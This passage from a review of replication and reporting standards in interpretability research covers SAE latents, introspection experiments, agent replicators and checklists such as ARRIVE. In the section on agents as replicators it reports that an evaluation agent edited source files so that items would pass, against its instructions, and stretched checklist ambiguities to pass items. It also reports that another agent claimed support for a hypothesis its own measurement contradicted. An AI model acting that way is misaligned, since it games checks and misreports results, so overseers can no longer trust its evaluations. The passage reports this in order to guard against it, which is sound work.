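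Agreement with the judges fell to about 45% on average for weaker versions of the system that could read only the final report or could not run the code. These versions marked too many items as failed, particularly on whether findings generalised. An AI reviewer that only reads a paper is therefore a poor substitute for one that runs the experiments.

People still found 20 failures that the agent missed. One agent-made report presented a neuron's support for a hypothesis, +0.13, as an average over several tasks, but the figure came from the translation task alone. The generalisation checks are also lenient, since a finding needs only one successful example on a new model to pass.

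The judges took 2.2 hours per output on average, and 3.35 hours for human repositories, which took the agent about an hour. Few peer reviewers would spend as long on code as the judges did, so an automated check could be useful even if a person has to confirm each failure it reports.

### What repeated work has confirmed

Released materials have already allowed outsiders to correct important claims. Huang and colleagues could test GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL because both the labels and the model were public. Researchers have also repeated Anthropic's dictionary learning work by training SAEs on open models such as Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma, and they too found many latents with clear labels. But Heap and colleagues found similar label scores on random networks, and Paulo and Belrose found that many latents did not reappear when an SAE was retrained with a new seed. The finding that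 many latents have clear labels has held up better than the assumption that those labels identify a model's own units.

Circuit tracing, another Anthropic method, tracks how sparse latents influence one another to explain how a model reached an output. In June 2025, Loeffler and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published a replication that applied it to a simple mechanism researchers already understood. This is a sensible way to test a new method because the result can be checked against a known answer, but success on an easy case would not establish that the method works on mechanisms nobody has yet understood.

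Other outsiders have tried to use a released method for its intended purpose. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports negative results from applying activation oracles to AI safety tasks. The researchers blame how the oracles were trained more than the idea itself. They suggest training on models' written reasoning instead of ordinary text, and teaching oracles to admit uncertainty instead of giving vague or invented answers. Bauer and colleagues' improved oracles lend some support to the first suggestion, since they were trained on questions about written reasoning.

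Second Look Research, which ran a fellowship for replicating AI safety studies in 2026, is one of the few organisations that exist mainly to repeat other people's work. It was still looking for a full-time cofounder when *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* advertised the programme. One of its fellows, Dhoot, repeated a study of models' written reasoning, and the central finding held on 11 models from six families. This was a study of behaviour, so he could include closed models by prompting them and reading the answers, but an interpretability experiment usually needs the activations as well.

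### Findings on models that outsiders can't open

Some of the most discussed interpretability findings concern models whose weights have not been released. In 2025, Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether Claude models can detect changes to their own activations. He added the direction for a concept, such as "oceans", to the activations as the model ran and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 answered yes and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

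Outsiders have tried the experiment on open models, with mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result. Its author concludes that introspection is not a general property of large models further trained as assistants, and suspects that Anthropic's version of this training makes the difference. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, reports introspection in an open model, but the ability depended on the prompt.

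These results don't necessarily conflict. The Llama experiment required the model to report the injection in its answer, while vgel and colleagues measured changes in the logits, which is a more sensitive test. A different prompt might also have changed the result for Llama. The strength of a null result also depends on the number of trials. The chance of no successes in 20 trials is about 1% if a model detects injections 20% of the time, but 67% if it detects them 2% of the time. Since the 20% for Claude came from the best layer and strength, a fair replication also has to search for the best settings on the new model.

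*Introspection or entropy?* adds a useful null control. If a model can read its own state, it should say yes more often when asked about the injected concept than about a different one. In the open-model experiment, it said yes about equally often in both cases. The author attributes the apparent introspection to the way steering disturbs the model's output probabilities. The equal rates are good evidence against introspection in that experiment, but the result for Claude may have another cause. Only Anthropic, or someone with its permission, can run the same control on Claude's activations.

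Outsiders faced a similar limit when OpenAI used an SAE to identify a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) found comparable features in Llama and Qwen models that became more active after such fine-tuning. The researchers released their SAEs and code, and anyone can now browse the latents on the website Neuronpedia and use them to steer the models.

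Models from other developers seem to contain something similar, which makes the general idea more credible but doesn't confirm the feature in GPT-4o. OpenAI's analysis could still be mistaken, just as its finding could have been right even if the search of other models had failed. A paper on a closed model should therefore separate its claims about that model from its predictions about others, because outsiders can test only the predictions.

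A developer that won't publish a model's weights can still release part of the evidence.

| Partial release | What outsiders can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, model outputs and scoring code | Whether the scores follow from the outputs | Whether the reported activations or interventions are right |
| Activations for a fixed set of texts | Probes, SAEs and labels, including shuffled-label controls | Whether the model uses a feature, or how it behaves on new texts |
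| The same analysis on an open model | The method and the code | The finding about the closed model |
| Supervised access to run new experiments | New texts, controls and ablations | Anything the developer doesn't permit |

With a file of activations on 10,000 passages, outsiders could compare the legal latent with a linear probe and a keyword list. They would have to run the model to test whether ablating the latent makes it worse at completing contracts. Supervised access would allow this, and the developer could keep the weights private by running the outsiders' code on its own computers. Outsiders would have to trust that the developer ran the right model, so the arrangement should include a few experiments with known results.

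### AI agents as replicators

Replication takes time and seldom leads to a prestigious publication, so it is a good job to give AI agents. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents built for interpretability research. One agent proposes hypotheses using a database of 13,000 studies. Another designs and runs experiments with a library of 32 methods. A third checks whether the results can be traced to completed experiments and whether the conclusions hold when the method, dataset or model is changed. If they don't, a fourth decides what to revise.

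Wang, Fang and colleagues tested how reliably Mechanist carries out experiments by having it reproduce 16 existing papers. Human experts and the AI model Claude Opus 5 scored the attempts separately. The researchers report that Mechanist was more reliable than Claude Code alone and than an earlier AI-scientist system. The human scores matter because an AI judge could make the same mistakes as the AI it is scoring. But 16 papers is a small sample, and carrying out a published procedure is easier than noticing that the procedure was wrong.

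Mechanist also produces its own findings, which others will need to check. In one case study, it looked for attention heads in the open model Pythia-1B that separate facts from people's beliefs about them. Setting one head's output to zero lowered accuracy on questions about what someone believes from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on questions about the facts, asked after a mention of someone's mistaken belief, stayed at 0.71. Setting a different group of heads to zero lowered accuracy on the factual questions from 0.78 to 0.21. An outsider would first want to know why the starting accuracy on those questions was about 0.71 in one experiment and 0.78 in the other. Because zero ablation can be misleading, they should also try replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from donor prompts, and compare the heads with random ones. The model and Mechanist's code are both public, so an outsider could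 do all of this.

An agent may also repeat a published conclusion because it already had access to it. Many of the papers that researchers would ask an agent to replicate are in its training data, and an agent with a database of studies can look up others. In Bai and colleagues' IOI example, the agent concluded that its circuit strongly supported the published hypothesis even though its own measurement was negative. Bai and colleagues suspect that it may have been repeating what it had learned in training. They hide the original report from the replicating agent, which helps with new work but can't remove a famous result from the training data.

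Agents can also be too lenient when they judge results. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files so that an item would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and monitored the files for changes. The agent also tended to use ambiguities in the checklist to justify passing an item. A replication by an agent should therefore come with a full record of what the agent ran, including failed attempts and code changes.

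Researchers could use a null control to test whether an agent is repeating memorised answers. They would take 20 repositories with well-known findings and, without telling the agent, alter the data or model in ten of them so that the effect disappears. A reliable agent should report the effect in the ten intact repositories and in none of the altered ones. If it reports the effect in nine intact repositories and seven altered ones, its 90% success rate on the intact ones is due more to prior expectations than to measurement.

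## What reporting rules have been proposed, and would they work?

Reporting rules would require researchers to disclose what they already know about a study, such as that they never tried a random network or that they picked the best of 16,000 latents. They could do this in two sentences, while an outsider may spend days rerunning the study to find out. Three recent papers propose rules for interpretability. They overlap, but one concentrates on vague claims, another on hidden assumptions, and the third on criticism that appears after publication and few readers find.

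### A measurable error for every explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network. Researchers fit this simplified model to data, so it can be wrong by an amount they can measure. Authors would specify which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they score a wrong answer. If $q$ is a question drawn from a distribution $\mu$, $N(q)$ is the network's answer and $e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, the error is

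$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(N(q),\,e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are.

Suppose the explanation is "this latent is active only on legal text", and every question is whether the latent is active on a particular passage. If $D$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, $L$ is the share of passages for which the explanation gives the wrong prediction. Many existing scores have this form. For instance, in an interchange intervention, each question is what the network outputs after a swap, and $L$ is one minus the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

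The lowest error that any permitted explanation can reach is the residual error, and authors would report it so that readers can spot misspecification.

Authors would also report:

- whether the evidence singles out one explanation or leaves several;
- how much the result varies with seeds, datasets and choices in the analysis;
- what the same analysis returns under null controls, such as random networks;
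- whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

They wouldn't have to use the notation, but they should be able to name each choice if someone asked. The rule makes their choice of questions visible, but doesn't stop them from choosing ones that favour their explanation. It also sets no limit on the error, which seems right because a label that is wrong on 10% of passages may be good enough for browsing an archive but useless for monitoring a model.

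### Assumptions behind causal claims

Lin and Liu, in *Position* (2026), borrow a habit from econometrics. An economist who claims that a training course raised wages has to state the assumptions behind the claim, for instance that people who took the course were otherwise comparable to those who didn't. Critics can then attack a particular assumption. Lin and Liu want the same from any interpretability paper that makes a causal claim. Its authors would:

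- state in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or association;
- name the method that is supposed to establish the cause;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, show what happens to the result if it fails, or state what finding would count against it;
- discuss how the conclusions would change if a key assumption were false.

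Their main complaint is that researchers offer a good score where they should defend an assumption. The table gives four examples.

| Reported result | Assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|
| Patching an activation changes the output | The effect doesn't pass through a dormant or parallel route |
| Steering with a latent changes behaviour | The dictionary is the model's own, and the latent has no simpler parts |
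| An alignment has a high IIA | The search didn't find a spurious match |
| Ablation has no effect | The concept isn't spread over other components |

Lin and Liu illustrate the second row with work by Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. This finding is a problem for earlier papers that assumed, without saying so, that a latent was one of the model's own units. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes a similar proposal but also asks authors to name the set of explanations that their interventions can't distinguish.

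Authors can only disclose assumptions they have thought of. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper on the IOI circuit for not addressing the danger of parallel routes, but Makelov and colleagues described that danger only after the paper was published. Lin and Liu's templates, which list the known assumptions for each method, may therefore be more useful than the general disclosure rule.

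### Two audits and four coders' questions

Lin and Liu checked how often papers already do this. In the first audit, one coder read ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed assumptions in part. None had a test that could refute its main causal claim, but three had a partial one. Five papers used a validation score as causal evidence without discussing the assumptions this requires, and three used one with caveats. The other two kept validation scores separate from causal evidence, and both were written to criticise existing methods.

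Lin and Liu hand-picked these papers, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. The standard is also somewhat formal. Wang and colleagues defined completeness for their circuit and tested it, which is more useful to readers than a numbered assumption that it is complete.

In the second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers but saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 contains a dedicated section on assumptions, which the coders couldn't have known from an abstract. The claim is probably true, since such a section isn't customary in the field, but the evidence for it comes from the ten papers that someone actually read.

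The coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of papers that both coders gave the same code, and $P_e$ is the share expected if they had assigned codes at random in the same proportions.

| Question | Same code | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
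| Could a reported test refute the claim? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score replace an assumption? | 77% | 0.43 |

On disclosure, the coders agreed on 17 papers, and would have agreed on about 12 by chance. On the last question, 19 of the 30 papers had the fault if disagreements were resolved in the paper's favour, and 26 if they were resolved against it. Another coder who repeated the work agreed even less with the stricter set of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.08 on disclosure and 0.25 on validation scores.

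Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case, because clear disclosure would have been easy to code. That may be part of the explanation, but the coders had only abstracts, and the coding rules may be vague. The disagreement also suggests that a disclosure rule could be hard to enforce. Reviewers would have to make much the same judgement about whether a paper's assumptions were adequate, and two reviewers of the same paper might well reach opposite verdicts.

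A larger survey found a similar neglect of definitions. In another *Position* paper from 2026, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining models. The papers came from the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences of 2023 and 2024. Gemini classed 77% as proposing a new method and 56% as measuring faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve.

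The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22 (88%). The 12% error rate is about as large as the 11% of papers reported to have a formal definition, so the true share could be close to zero or twice as high. The contrast with the 77% still holds. In their own checklist, the researchers ask for a precise objective, a claim that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use, and an evaluation with the intended users. They intend it for methods that are supposed to help somebody, not for research aimed only at understanding networks.

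### Reviewing after publication

Lan and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that much of the best criticism never gets into a paper. For example, a researcher rechecked the IOI circuit with a stricter test and found that it recovered only a fraction of the original effect. This result appeared in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where few readers of the IOI paper would look.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for such comments, along with failed experiments, partial results and reruns. Users could also propose guidelines there, such as a recommended test for circuits, and others would attach experiments that support or undermine them. The guidelines would stay open to revision, and auditors could adopt those that held up.

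The platform would also trace claims to evidence. The claim that a model uses a legal latent might depend on a plot of ablation results, which depends on the assumption that mean ablation is suitable for these texts. If someone showed that the assumption was false, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert everyone who followed it. An ordinary citation points to a whole paper, so a reader can't tell which plot a later claim relies on. Lan and colleagues would let researchers keep rival dependency graphs, because people disagree about what a claim depends on.

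Lan and colleagues also suggest that software could calculate a probability for each claim. This seems the weakest part of the proposal, because somebody would have to choose the strength of every link, and the resulting number would look more precise than those choices. They say that the scores should only be suggestions.

Their worked example is an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks in patients' descriptions. The auditors fix the model version and seeds, inspect the prompts, rerun the patching experiments and get similar plots. They notice only afterwards that the study measured success by the probability of the answer "urgent". When they use the difference in logits between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, some supposedly important components have no effect or a harmful one.

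This can happen because the model divides its probability among thousands of tokens, so two answers can both become more likely at once. Suppose patching raises the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 30% and that of "non-urgent" from 5% to 20%. The probability of "urgent" has tripled, but the logit difference has fallen from 0.69 to 0.41 because the probability of "non-urgent" has quadrupled.

Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool in which a language model checks a written explanation of a circuit against a list. Given a toy account of an IOI circuit, it marked most items as satisfied but flagged repeated seeds and ties between components as missing. Such a tool can find omissions, but it can't tell whether the explanation is true. Bai and colleagues found that AI evaluators that read only a report agreed poorly with human judges.

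A shared vocabulary would help too. Lan and colleagues call an exact rerun a "replication" and a rerun under new conditions a "reproduction", while many other researchers use the words the other way round. Researchers should state what they changed and what they kept the same.

### What general checklists leave out

Researchers who submit to NeurIPS already complete a checklist of 16 questions on matters such as their paper's claims, limitations, proofs, experimental details, data and code. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an interpretability paper, reprints the checklist's instructions. Authors answer yes, no or "N/A" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. The conference rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but answering "no" is not generally a reason for rejection. Reviewers see the answers, and the final paper includes them.

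REFORMS, which Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024, is for scientists who use machine learning to study other subjects, such as disease or civil war. Its 32 questions cover every stage of a study, from its design to how far its results generalise. Some carry over well to interpretability, particularly those about leakage. Leakage, where information about the test data gets into training, can affect a probe as easily as a medical classifier. But REFORMS is written for studies that use a model to make predictions, whereas interpretability papers make claims about the model itself.

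Researchers who report a legal latent could truthfully answer "yes" to every relevant question on the NeurIPS checklist. They could release their code, describe their settings, admit some limitations and put error bars on every score. Readers still might not learn how many latents the researchers examined, whether an untrained network contains an equally good one, or whether "formal English" would describe the latent just as well. The error bars may only show how the score varies between passages, not whether the latent reappears when the SAE is retrained.

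| Rules | What authors write | If they don't | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dead Salmons* workflow | Target, permitted explanations, error, uncertainty, nulls, alternatives, scope | No penalty in the proposal | Doesn't require a rival baseline |
| Lin and Liu's protocol | Type of claim, method, numbered assumptions, tests of them | Reviewers could object, if venues adopt it | Applies only to causal claims |
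| Lan and colleagues' system | Links from each claim to its evidence | Anyone can challenge the claim in public | The community has yet to write the guidelines |
| NeurIPS checklist | Short answers on claims, limitations, code, data and statistics | Rejection without review if it is missing | Doesn't ask about null controls or other explanations |
| REFORMS | Answers on data, modelling, leakage, uncertainty and generalisation | Depends on the journal | Treats the model as a tool |

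A narrower template can make an omission obvious. *How to Report a Baseline*, a page on an informal website, asks anyone reporting an IIA to include the scores of 100 random vectors and three untrained networks, as well as the best published score. Its example gives a score of 0.48 for one component and marks the entries for random vectors and untrained networks "NOT YET COMPUTED". A reader can see immediately that the score has no null control, which might take an hour to work out from an ordinary paper.

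### An invented report on one latent

The three main proposals overlap enough to fit into a short form. The following example, including its numbers, is invented. Researchers have trained an SAE with 16,000 latents on layer 12 of a small language model. The first draft of their abstract reads: "We found the model's feature for legal language, latent 3,071."

They test the latent on 250 English passages of each of eight kinds.

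| Passages | Number that activate the latent |
|---|---|
| Contracts other than leases | 230 |
| Court rulings | 225 |
| Statutes | 220 |
| Leases | 25 |
| Workplace policies | 125 |
| Academic articles | 10 |
| News reports | 5 |
| Recipes | 0 |

The label "legal language" is wrong on 440 of the 2,000 passages, made up of 300 legal passages that don't activate the latent and 140 non-legal passages that do. The label "legal language other than leases" is wrong on only 240. The authors then complete the form one line at a time.

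| Line | Invented entry | Wording the entry allows |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One model, layer 12, English passages from eight sources | "Latent 3,071 detects legal language in English text in this model." |
| Type of claim | Association, with no ablation or patching | "Latent 3,071 is active on legal language", but not "the model uses latent 3,071" |
| Selection | Best of 16,000 latents on 500 other passages | "The best latent we found is active on legal language." |
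| Error | 22% for "legal language", 12% if the label excludes leases | "It is active on most legal passages but on few leases." |
| Null control | With the second label, the best latents from three untrained networks are wrong on 24–27% | "It fits the label better than any latent we found in three untrained networks." |
| Uncertainty | Error of 11–14% on new samples; similar latent in three of four retrained SAEs | "We found such a latent in four of five SAEs." |
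| Alternatives | "Formal rules and rulings other than leases" is also wrong on 12% | "It may respond to formal rules and rulings in general." |
| Scope | No other models, layers or languages | "We don't know whether other models have a similar latent." |

The final abstract might read: "In one small model, we found a latent that is active on about 90% of English contracts, statutes and court rulings, but only 10% of leases. It may respond to formal rules and rulings in general. A similar latent appeared in four of five SAEs. We did not test whether the model uses it."

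The two labels tie because half of the workplace policies activate the latent. The 125 active policies are errors under the narrower label, and the 125 inactive ones are errors under the wider label. More passages of the same eight kinds wouldn't settle which label is better, but researchers could compare the active policies with the inactive ones or test other formal rules, such as those of a chess federation.

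To claim that the model uses the latent, they would need an ablation and Lin and Liu's list of assumptions. They would have to argue, for instance, that the ablation removed only information about law, and that a drop in performance on contracts didn't come from general damage to the model. To recommend the latent for searching an archive, they would need a rival baseline. If a keyword list classified 94% of the passages correctly and the latent 78%, they should drop the recommendation but could keep the rest of the abstract.

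The revised claim is less impressive than the first draft, but another researcher can test each part of it. The form took eight short entries. Running the null control and retraining the SAEs take most of the work, and authors who lack the resources for those steps could enter "not done" and remove the corresponding sentence.

### Objections to standards

Some researchers worry that a completed checklist gives false assurance. Lin and Liu accept that authors could fill the assumptions section with stock phrases, and they want reviewers to distinguish these from real tests. Lan and colleagues say that nobody should treat their guidelines as the final test of a study. Asking for results is a better protection, because anyone can write "we assume that the dictionary reflects the model's own features" without testing it. An author who has to enter the scores of three untrained networks must run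 them, admit to not running them, or make up the scores.

Cost is a more serious objection for SAEs than for probes, and requiring researchers to train SAEs on random networks would favour large laboratories. Allowing "not done" as an answer avoids this, provided that researchers then make correspondingly weaker claims.

Standards could also discourage exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mostly avoids this problem by exempting exploratory work, but a later paper may still cite an exploratory hypothesis as a finding. Lan and colleagues' links between claims and evidence would help, because anyone who followed a link could see when the only evidence was a single example.

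Others say that the field is too young for standards, because many of its methods may soon be obsolete and because useful methods in deep learning generally came long before theories that explained them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that everyone could see accuracy improve in deep learning, while research on explanations has no such clear signal of progress. Lan and colleagues answer that general approaches such as patching and steering will last even if particular techniques don't, and that an early draft of standards would at least reveal where researchers disagree.

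The objection holds for scores and thresholds. If a conference in 2023 had required a high IIA for every causal claim, Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps could have met the requirement on networks with random weights. A rule requiring authors to report the same analysis on an untrained network would have exposed the problem. Standards should specify which questions authors must answer and let them choose the measures.

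Some people think usefulness on real tasks is the only test that matters. If steering with a latent makes a model safer, they don't much care what the latent represents. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define success and check that the benchmark resembles real use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a usefulness score can be a method artefact if nobody compares it with a null control or reports its uncertainty.

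The right test of whether a method is useful is a fair comparison on the task, and users' impressions are not a good substitute. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 76% said the methods had helped moderately or significantly. Yet 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either not evaluated its faithfulness or assumed it. People who found the methods useful may also have been more willing to answer. A fair comparison may be all a paper needs to support a claim of usefulness, but it can't support a claim about mechanism.

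### Evidence from other fields

The best evidence on whether a checklist changes what authors report comes from animal research. The ARRIVE guidelines (2010) list what a paper on live animals should report, such as how the researchers assigned animals to groups. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested them at the journal PLOS ONE. The journal randomly divided 1,689 submissions into two groups. It asked authors in one group to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they had addressed each item, and handled the other submissions as usual. Authors, editors and reviewers didn't know about the trial.

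Two trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper belonged to, then examined each of the 672 accepted papers. None met all 38 items. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items in the ordinary group and 39.5% in the checklist group. The only item that improved significantly was the description of how the animals were kept, including their food and light, which rose from 52% to 74% of papers. Important protections against bias were still rarely reported. For example, about 19% of papers in each group reported whether the person measuring the outcome knew which treatment an animal had received.

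The checklist may have had a small general benefit. In the detailed results, compliance was higher in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 items and lower on only six, although most of the differences were small and the items aren't independent, because they come from the same papers. Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect large improvements, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, so it could have missed a small one. The checklist also increased the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

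The trial also shows that a completed checklist can give false assurance. Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 came with a completed checklist, and none of those papers fully complied either. The journal never compared the checklists with the manuscripts. Hair and colleagues conclude that asking for a checklist isn't enough, but they mention better results from journals that did more. Reporting improved at ten Nature journals after they made a checklist compulsory at the first revision, compared with similar journals. Checking compliance during peer review has also led to improvements.

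Medical researchers have had a reporting standard for randomised trials, CONSORT, since 1996. Hair and colleagues report that journals' endorsement of CONSORT and a similar guideline appears to have improved reporting, although it is often unclear what the journals did to enforce them. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, because journals that endorse a standard may already be more careful. An editor can check some of CONSORT's items at a glance, such as whether the title includes the word "randomised" (Hopewell, Chan and Collins, 2025, *CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist*).

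MIAME, a 2001 standard for reporting experiments that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, has a mixed record, though Lan and colleagues cite it as a successful precedent. In 2009, Ioannidis and colleagues tried to repeat one analysis from each of 18 *Nature Genetics* papers on such experiments. They reproduced two in principle and six in part. They could not reproduce the other ten, mainly because data were missing, even though the journal required authors to deposit their data.

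NeurIPS had more success with code. In 2019 it began to expect, but not require, authors to release code with accepted papers. According to Pineau and colleagues, who ran the conference's reproducibility programme, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters. The policy may explain only part of the rise, because the conference introduced a checklist at the same time, releasing code was already becoming more common, and there was no control group. A link to code is also of limited use if the code doesn't run.

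Reporting rules for interpretability should begin with a few items that reviewers can check quickly. In the ARRIVE trial, assessors agreed very well on whether a title named the species (kappa 0.90), but agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether a paper specified its unit of analysis. "How many untrained networks did you test, and what did they score?" resembles the species question. Reviewers should also ask whether the identification assumptions are adequate, but that is closer to the unit-of-analysis question, so a conference can't expect them to answer it consistently.

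### Adoption by late 2026

None of the three main papers names a conference, journal or laboratory that has adopted its rules. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* addresses its workflow to authors, who can use it without anyone's permission. Lin and Liu ask NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add their protocol to existing checklists. Lan and colleagues had no users for their platform when they published, and they planned to test the idea through surveys and workshops. The Association for Computational Linguistics accepted their paper for its 2026 conference, but that is approval of a proposal and not a decision to follow it. (The association's page for Lan and colleagues' paper does include a checklist file, so it has a general checklist of its own.)

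The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines list "Negative Results" as a type of contribution, which gives researchers somewhere to publish a failed replication. They also list "Concept & Feasibility", for promising ideas that a single paper can't fully validate, which gives some protection to exploratory work. The conference will present papers on whether published findings can be reproduced, once the journal TMLR has accepted them. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's leaderboards standardise some comparisons between methods, but submission is voluntary.

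A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes its own evaluation protocol. Barez, Lan and Oozeer co-wrote both the survey and the paper that proposes the reviewing platform, so the survey's support for common standards is not independent evidence that other researchers have adopted them.
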